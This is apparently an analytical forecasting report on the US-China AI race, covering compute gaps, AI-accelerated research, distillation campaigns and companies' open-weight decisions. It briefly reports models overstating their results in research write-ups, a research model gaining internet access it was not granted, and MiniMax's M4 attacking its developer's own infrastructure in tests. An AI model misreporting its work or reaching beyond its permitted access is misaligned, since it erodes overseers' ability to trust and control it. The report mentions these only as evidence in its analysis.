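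Compute therefore affects the race with a delay, through discoveries that arrive irregularly. For example, Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, yet o3 scored 149 on the capabilities index and GPT-4o only 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. At 14 points a year, the 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress, which nobody could have predicted by counting chips.

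OpenAI may have made another such jump in 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well 13 of its models, before reinforcement learning, predict text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who attributes a large part of the industry's acceleration to more efficient use of compute. The measure covers one company and one kind of text, so it doesn't show that models improved seven times as fast at anything else.

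If the new methods stay secret, the American lead will grow even with the same compute gap. If they spread quickly, the lag in months could shrink, because everyone would reach each level of ability sooner. In the simple model, raising the yearly gain from shared methods from sixfold to twelvefold cuts the lag from ten months to eight. Chip counts are therefore a good reason to expect an American company to lead next year, but they don't reliably predict the size of that lead.

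### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, which could make a lead grow by itself. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its follower when its models become good enough to triple the speed of its research. In the six months before the follower reaches the same point, the leader makes progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace, so the gap in ability triples.

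What happens next depends on the follower. The table shows both gaps a year after the leader speeds up:

| The follower | Lag | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Triples its speed at the same time as the leader | 2 months | 6 |
| Triples its speed on reaching the same ability, six months later | 6 months | 18 |
| Never speeds up | 10 months | 30 |

In the middle row, the follower repeats the leader's history six months late. The lag stays the same while the gap in ability triples, so a forecaster who tracks only the lag would miss the change. At the old rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month lag is a gap of seven points, which would grow to 21. In the bottom row, both the lag and the gap keep growing.

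Some evidence suggests that a speed-up has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic's unusually fast rise on the ECI between June and November also suggests a speed-up, but that comparison is based on two releases.

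The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

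Their methods give dates more than a year apart. Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Extending the trend in AI's ability to choose good experiments gives July or September 2027. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. The forecast is also new. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their expectations had barely changed, and the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so its uncertainty carries over to the new dates.

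Others explain the acceleration differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes the work of AI systems. To double research speed with no extra compute, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold. If compute doubles as well, labour only has to double. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

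Anthropic's speedup may simply reflect catching up with OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup may have come from the same kind of training, applied later. If so, it was a one-time increase and gives no reason to expect further acceleration. This doesn't easily explain OpenAI's results since February, though, because those measure models before any reinforcement learning.

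Direct tests show that AI still had trouble with the most creative part of the work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method. The experiment is good evidence that the summer's models could not replace leading researchers, but much weaker evidence on whether they could speed those researchers up by writing code and running experiments.

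The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that self-accelerating research would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree partly over how far research can accelerate before it runs short of something other than researchers, such as compute for experiments.

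Under Tadepalli's formula, a developer with the same labour as the leader but a tenth of the compute would do research at 10^(−0.45), or about 35 percent, of the leader's speed. It would probably have less labour too, because AI researchers also run on chips. Epoch expects this to widen the gap in ability within a few years even if the compute gap stays the same. A Chinese company in that position would fall between the middle and bottom rows of the table, unless it could learn the leader's discoveries without repeating the research.

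Automation should therefore make a forecaster more confident that an American company will lead at the end of 2027, but less confident about the size of the gap. It could also make it easier to predict which company will lead. The leading company changed about every three months in 2026, partly because the top companies were close. If research moves three times as fast, a one-month lead equals three months of progress at the old pace, so a company that kept its methods secret could stay in first place for longer than leaders did in 2026.

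## How quickly can a follower copy the leader, and can the leader prevent it?

A company might stay ahead longer by keeping its methods secret, but AI methods have not stayed secret for long. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI introduced o1.

Epoch AI describes three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might keep up. It can invent better methods faster than the leader does, reproduce the leader's ideas, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Only invention could put the follower ahead. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that doubles what both get out of their chips leaves the gap at tenfold.

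### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips pushes researchers to find methods that use less compute. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that requires less compute. Leaders may also avoid risky ideas because they lose more when a training run fails.

Even so, Epoch thinks the leader probably invents faster, because testing ideas takes compute and richer companies can pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google invented the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), and OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

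When a follower publishes its inventions, the leader can use them too. DeepSeek described both of its methods in papers, so American developers could apply them to far more chips than DeepSeek had.

### Reproducing the leader's ideas

The clearest case of copying comes from biology, where a small team of academics took less than seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew the general design but not the details. DeepMind published those in July 2021, on the same day the team published its own system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing to train.

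Reasoning models spread just as fast. Several developers had their own within months of o1, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI also heard informally that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the idea.

DeepSeek's R1 followed o1 by four months, and RoseTTAFold followed AlphaFold 2 by seven. Both gaps are close to the usual lag between American and Chinese models, so the spread of ideas might explain much of China's ability to keep up. But these cases may be unrepresentative, because people tend to forget failed copies. The R1 case is also disputed, since OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on o1's hidden reasoning, so RoseTTAFold is clearer evidence of what a follower can do with ideas alone.

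Epoch doubts that copying helps followers much more than leaders. Researchers move between companies in both directions, and leaders read the followers' papers. A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would move on. Economists have found that when other firms working on similar technology spend 10 percent more on research, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. This benefit is hard to translate into compute, but it looks far too small to offset a tenfold gap.

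Still, the follower has more to learn from the leader than the leader has from the follower, so copying probably helps the follower somewhat. The leader can slow copying by publishing less, but it can't easily hide that a new approach works, because customers see the results. Competitors can learn where to look from that alone.

### Training on a rival's outputs

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In the original technical sense of distillation, the new model also learns the probability that the existing model gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so a competitor has to train on the text of the answers.

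DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to test how much a student model can learn, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens. The table gives the results on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader mathematics test (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond). Size means the number of parameters a model uses to process each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
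|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The seven-billion-parameter student keeps 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent on GPQA Diamond, so MATH alone would make it look nearly as good as R1. The smallest student gets 84 percent on MATH, but its 34 percent on GPQA Diamond is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers.

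The estimated compute savings vary in the same way. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. A developer that distils the skills a famous benchmark tests can therefore look much closer to the leader than it is.

User preference is an equally poor guide. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI distilled from its larger ones, only 56 percent of the time. In March 2026, the best American model also had a 56 percent chance of beating the best Chinese one on Arena.

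There is little broader evidence. The American open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods used, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving, based largely on cases like these. In the simple compute model of the lag, a twofold saving shortens the lag by about three months and a threefold saving by about five. If Epoch is right, Chinese developers who lost all access to American outputs would eventually fall three to five months further behind.

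### Do the best Chinese developers still need it?

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and has helped build Olmo, thinks the benefit of training on a rival's answers is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that those answers are most useful at the start of post-training, when a model learns from worked examples. The reinforcement learning that follows now accounts for much more of the final performance. In that stage a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's attempts are no substitute. Most of the compute goes into generating the model's own attempts, so a developer can't avoid using it by copying a rival.

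Researchers who build fully open models have often found that a smaller model is a better teacher for distillation than the strongest one. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as the research physics in the CritPt benchmark.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that outputs from American models give a model a good start in reasoning, but that Chinese progress wouldn't slow much without them. Axios reported in July that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't think Kimi K3's performance could be "explained away by distillation". Ball's view deserves some weight because OpenAI has itself accused a Chinese developer of distillation.

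Kevin Xu writes in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they are short of good training data, and China has few specialist firms like those that sell such data to American developers. ByteDance and Xiaomi can draw on data from their own products. Xu predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, mostly for the start-ups, because a Chinese data industry would grow to meet the demand.

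### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

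In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Xu had placed Alibaba among the companies with less need to distil. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, dates the campaign to between 22 April and 5 June. It cautions that all these counts are Anthropic's own and that nobody has independently verified them.

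Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* used the February figures to estimate how much distillation could have helped the labs. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. MiniMax's 13 million and Moonshot's 3.4 million might together have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, which is enough to improve a model noticeably. The set of worked examples used for Olmo 3 had 20 billion.

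However, the developers with the most exchanges did not have the best models. Alibaba and MiniMax had by far the most, while Moonshot and DeepSeek shared the Chinese lead in the spring and Moonshot took it again in July. The comparison is rough because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, and only with its own models. It is still some evidence against the idea that distillation decides which Chinese developer does well.

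Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), went further in a joint advisory in September. They accused six companies of making distillation the "core" of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said the Chinese government probably knew. They also said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5, an accusation that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made in July.

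Fable 5 is unlikely to have contributed much to K3, because customers could use it for only about 18 days before K3 came out. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June and began restoring access on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used some of Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

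The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used it for later versions. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but their published evidence is stronger for the claim that distillation is common than for the claim that it is the core of Chinese AI development.

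### The replies

Researchers outside the US government said the evidence against K3 was missing, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

According to a US official interviewed by Reuters in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. The US official also said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

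For the same story, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation to get cheap models into factories, but they don't tell companies to distil American models.

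These records are good evidence that Chinese researchers distil American models openly and often. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because many of the projects produced small models for specific tasks.

Prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model. The legal position differs because Moonshot allows this use of its model, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competitors.

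### Blocking accounts

Anthropic looks for patterns of use that suggest distillation, bans the accounts responsible, checks some kinds of new customers more carefully and shares warning signs with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. The three agencies recommended similar steps, including subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. If a company wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer will get worse answers without knowing why.

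The early results were not encouraging. Anthropic described its defences in February, and the campaign it attributes to Alibaba began two months later and was larger than the three earlier ones combined. Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, though, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean its defences failed.

A follower blocked by one company can also switch to another. According to NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot distilled models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. Interconnects predicts that stopping distillation will be much harder than restricting chip shipments, since any company that sells access to a model also sells the answers a competitor could train on.

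### Withholding the best models

The surest way for a leader to prevent copying is not to sell the model. Anthropic has restricted its strongest models to selected users since it announced Mythos Preview in April. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5 and uses the same underlying model. It passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 is designed to give poorer answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

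These restrictions inconvenience ordinary customers. Many complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a filter it added later flags more harmless requests during routine coding. That filter targets hacking, but one aimed at distillation would also interrupt more legitimate work as it caught more copying.

A government can make restricting access much more expensive. On 12 June, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Access began to return 19 days later (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Anthropic understood that the government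 was worried about a way around the safeguards, not about distillation, but a cut-off to stop copying would lose the same sales. According to Interconnects, no leading developer is likely to stop selling API access to its models, because too much of the business depends on it.

Hacking offers a partial test of whether withholding answers works, because American models have refused many requests about it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 was good at general tasks and weak at hacking because Moonshot could distil Claude's answers on the first but not the second. This explanation is plausible, but the other Chinese models don't fit it. It would lead us to expect GLM-5.2 to be further behind in hacking than overall, but CAISI put it about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. DeepSeek V4 was weak at hacking, but also at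 abstract puzzles, which safety filters don't block.

### What would show that the defences work

Neither the number of banned accounts nor one late Chinese release is enough to show whether defences against distillation work. Blocking distillation entirely might add three to five months to the lag, but the timing of releases alone can change the lag by that much. Any effect will also take time to appear, because developers collect answers months before they release the model trained on them. The first Chinese models built mostly under the defences of autumn 2026 will probably come out in the spring of 2027.

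A Chinese model would match Fable 5.2 around 9 June 2027 under the seven-month rule, or in November at Moonshot's earlier rate of improvement. A match by June would show that the defences had done little, especially as Washington has also tightened the chip rules. The lack of a match by then would be less informative, because the cause could be the defences, the shortage of chips or the faster American progress of the autumn.

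Comparing companies would help separate these causes. If Xu is right, better defences should slow Moonshot and MiniMax more than ByteDance and Xiaomi. But a chip shortage could also hit start-ups harder, so the comparison works best between companies with similar access to chips.

Comparing skills avoids that problem, since a shortage of chips should hold back all of a model's skills. CAISI or AISI could test the next Chinese flagship separately on tasks that American models answer freely and tasks that they refuse. If the lag grew to nine months on the refused tasks and stayed at five on the others, withholding would be the most likely reason, unless American developers had also put extra effort into the refused skills. If the two lags stayed within about a month of each other, the refusals would be frustrating American companies' customers for little gain in the race, apart from any safety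 benefit.

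## Why do AI developers change strategy without warning?

At every release, developers choose whether to publish the model's weights, and withholding a model from some customers is one version of that choice. Epoch AI thinks it is probably harder to predict who will publish weights than how much compute developers will have. Meta, Baidu, OpenAI and Alibaba have all changed course since 2024, and two of them have done so twice.

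Decisions about whether to release models openly affect the race because competitors can study an open model and build on it. If the licence permits, any company with enough chips can also sell access to the model, which limits what its developer can charge.

### Four companies that changed course

Meta was the best-known American defender of open models. In a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness protects privacy, makes models safer by letting many people examine them, and brings in outside help. He added that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little. During 2025 the press reported that Meta might keep its largest Llama 4 model closed, and later that it might do the same with its next generation. In July 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced a new flagship,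 but the company did not publish its weights. Several events help explain the change. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta then spent heavily on a new laboratory, which gave it more reason to charge for the results.

Meta has since partly returned to releasing open models. In April 2026 it apparently planned to offer open versions "eventually". In August, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026), it published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer. The much larger Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, followed in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says many developers can use it for free, but the licence limits commercial use.

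Baidu, the Chinese search company, switched from closed to open-source AI models. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). Five months after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Baidu published its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek as a reason. It has kept to the new policy, publishing one version of ERNIE 5.5 on 6 November 2026 and another on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

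OpenAI published no new open-weight language model for more than five years after GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January 2025, 11 days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the issue wasn't the company's top priority. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that August, after postponing them twice. It still keeps its flagship models closed, and by October 2026 Meta was claiming to have the best American open-weight model, so open release seems to have remained a secondary priority for OpenAI.

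Alibaba changed direction twice in 2026. In April, Epoch AI saw signs that it was moving towards closed releases. In July, on the weekend after Kimi K3 came out, Alibaba announced an open model with 2.4 trillion parameters. It launched that model, Qwen3.8-Max, on 3 August and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Three and a half months later, it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), though it promised smaller open versions (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*).

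Interconnects reports that Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed, which would make the open Qwen3.8-Max the exception. Stan instead treats the closed Qwen4-Max as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba seems more likely to have closed Qwen4-Max to protect its cloud business than to raise the price. Other cloud companies can't undercut Alibaba on a model they don't have. Qwen4-Max also costs less, at $4.50 per million output tokens compared with $6 for foreign users of Qwen3.8-Max.

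These changes also make Epoch's gap between open and closed models a less reliable proxy for the gap between China and the United States. If Alibaba keeps its best models closed and Meta publishes more of its own, the two gaps could diverge.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

According to Interconnects, Chinese companies originally released free models for practical reasons. They needed users, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco, and free models brought them all three. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says popular downloads also help a new company attract staff, investors and customers. Companies with few chips benefit further because other people supply the hardware. Chinese customers are also less willing to pay for software, so a Chinese company that gives its model away loses less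 revenue at home than an American one would.

Luong counts 337 Chinese open models in 2025, up from 32 in 2022, and 622 American ones, up from 213. Open models already outnumbered closed ones in China in 2023, so the shift to open models began well before R1 drew attention to it.

Government support is older still. A 2015 Chinese plan encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI. Beijing also subsidises the use of AI models, which brings their developers customers at low prices. In July 2026, Xi Jinping endorsed open source in a speech. According to Interconnects, this was the first known public comment on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader.

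Open models also put pressure on competitors' prices. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index, but K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Interconnects argues that strong open models reduce the profit that closed developers can invest in their next models and make it harder for them to raise money. Weakening closed developers in this way would help every Chinese developer, but the company that gives its model away bears the cost alone, so this is a better reason for a government to encourage openness than for a company to choose it.

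American chip controls may have added to these incentives. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers "forked" language-model projects, meaning they copied the code to change it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The timing is consistent with controls making developers more interested in software they can run and modify themselves. However, forks measure what developers copied, not what companies decided to publish, and both governments had promoted open-source AI before the controls began.

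### What could make them stop

Money is the most obvious reason to close a model, but a company can also charge for an open one. In August, Alibaba was reportedly planning to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn from its next open model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). Moonshot had more customers than it could serve in July, so it could probably have sold a closed model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that it still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks after launch.

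Stock listings have not so far pushed companies towards closed models, even though shareholders want revenue. MiniMax raised $619 million in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was still announcing open models in August. Z.ai listed the same month as MiniMax and published GLM-5.2 in June. Baidu said in August that it was aiming for a Hong Kong listing by the end of the year (TechNode, *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier*, 2026), and it published ERNIE 5.5 in November. Investors may see downloads as a sign of future sales, but less than a year of trading is little evidence of how long they will stay patient.

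Security rules could change the policy of every Chinese company at once. In early July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought the rules might change soon. Anyone forecasting on 8 July had good reason to expect restrictions, but nine days later Xi gave the speech endorsing open source.

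That speech didn't settle the matter either. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next theme was risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese regulation of generative AI gives development and security equal emphasis, and Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance them.

Companies have begun to limit their own releases. Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). In December MiniMax announced M4, which in the company's tests broke published encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company left some of the model's abilities out of the public version and will offer them only to a few Chinese research institutions (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including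 delaying release of parameters*). DeepSeek adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

Some developers delay releasing weights, release restricted versions or charge large users for licences, so models are no longer simply open or closed. A forecast about whether a company's next flagship will be open needs to specify the model, the licence and how soon after launch the weights must appear.

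### Reasoning models, larger models and pauses

DeepSeek's move to reasoning models surprised investors more than it should have, because the company had put a preview online on 20 November 2024, two months before R1. Forecasters on the RAND platform seem to have given the preview little weight, since they rated China's chances of reaching Arena's top three slightly lower in late November than a month earlier.

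Moonshot surprised people with the size of Kimi K3, which is nearly three times as large as its predecessor. K3's design helps explain why a company short of chips would build such a large model. The model contains 896 "experts", which are separate groups of weights, and uses only 16 of them for each token. It therefore takes a lot of memory to store, but much less computing to run than its size suggests. Moonshot also said that changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. The company had described part of the design in an earlier paper, so specialists could have known about the method, but not the scale.

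Alibaba announced its own 2.4-trillion-parameter model within days of K3. Training a model that large takes much longer than a few days, so Alibaba must have chosen the size well before it saw K3, but it could have decided to publish the weights in response. Developers settle a model's size months before release but can decide whether to publish the weights at the last moment. A very well-informed outsider might learn the size early, when the company itself may not have decided whether the model will be open.

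OpenAI surprised outsiders by pausing some of its work twice in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reported a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Because an accident caused the September pause, forecasters could not have predicted its date by analysing OpenAI's commercial interests.

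The pauses lasted about 25 days in total and probably had little effect on the ranking. Even if all progress had stopped for that long, OpenAI would have lost about one ECI point at the usual pace of 14 points a year, or a little over two at the faster pace of the autumn. OpenAI still roughly matched Anthropic's record in mid-November. A three-month pause would have set OpenAI back three and a half points at the usual pace, enough to determine which company led.

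### Why outsiders miss the turns

A few people make these decisions, and one of them can change their mind. Zuckerberg and Li had both argued publicly for the policies their companies later dropped, so a forecaster who took them at their word would have been wrong both times. Altman's comment on Reddit was a better guide, but he qualified it enough that a reader could have dismissed it.

A competitor's release can also change the best choice overnight. Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million from a closed model if no competitor publishes an equally good one, but only $20 million if one does. Publishing its own weights would be worth $60 million without such a competitor and $40 million with one. If p is the probability that a competitor publishes, the expected values in millions of dollars are

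closed: 100 − 80p

open: 60 − 20p

The company should keep its model closed if p is below two-thirds and publish it if p is above. At 60 percent, a closed model is worth $52 million and an open one $48 million. At 70 percent, the closed model is worth $44 million and the open one $46 million. This small change in what the company expects of its competitors therefore reverses its policy, and outsiders see the new policy but not the changed expectation behind it.

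The numbers in the example are invented, and Alibaba's decision in November shows how much the outcome depends on the real ones. Moonshot had already published K3.1 Pro, which beat Qwen4-Max by 67.2 to 48.5 on one coding test in Alibaba's own charts. By the logic of the example, Alibaba should have published Qwen4-Max too, but it did not. It may have expected its cloud customers to buy the model anyway, or it may have worried about security. An outsider could not have predicted the decision without knowing how much each of these mattered to Alibaba.

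### How much was predictable?

Someone who thinks incentives drive these companies could reply that the direction of most strategy changes was predictable, even if the date wasn't. The table lists the best public sign before each change.

| Turn | Earlier sign | Time from sign to turn | Right direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek releases R1 | Preview of a reasoning model | 2 months | Yes |
| Baidu opens ERNIE 4.5 | R1's success | 5 months | Yes, despite Li's statements |
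| OpenAI publishes weights | Altman's comment on Reddit | 6 months | Yes |
| Meta closes its flagship | Press reports in 2025 | About a year | Yes |
| Moonshot builds K3 | K2 already had a trillion parameters | About a year | Yes, but not the size |
| Alibaba opens its largest model | Signs of a move towards closed releases | 3 months | No |
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | None | None | No |
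| Meta publishes Muse Spark Open | Plan to open models "eventually" | 6 months | Yes |
| Alibaba closes Qwen4-Max | Revenue-sharing plan | 3 months | Partly |

Six of the nine signs clearly pointed the right way, more than the surprise at the time would suggest. But the right signs are much easier to pick out afterwards, and other signs were not followed by a change. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese developers to close their models, and in May 2026 Anthropic thought the best ones were starting to close, but Moonshot and Baidu were still publishing weights in November.

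Developers also have incentives both to publish their models and to keep them closed, so incentives can explain almost any decision after the fact. Reach and a shortage of chips favour publishing, while revenue and security favour closure. In November 2026, Moonshot published its flagship model and Alibaba closed its own within two weeks of each other, under the same government. Differences between the companies, such as Alibaba's cloud business, may explain this, but Alibaba already had that business in August, when it promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max.

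Past changes give a rough starting probability. Meta, Baidu, OpenAI and Alibaba made six changes between open and closed release in the 28 months from July 2024 to November 2026, or about one per company every 19 months. If changes come at random at that rate, the chance that a given company makes at least one within t months is

1 − e^(−t/19)

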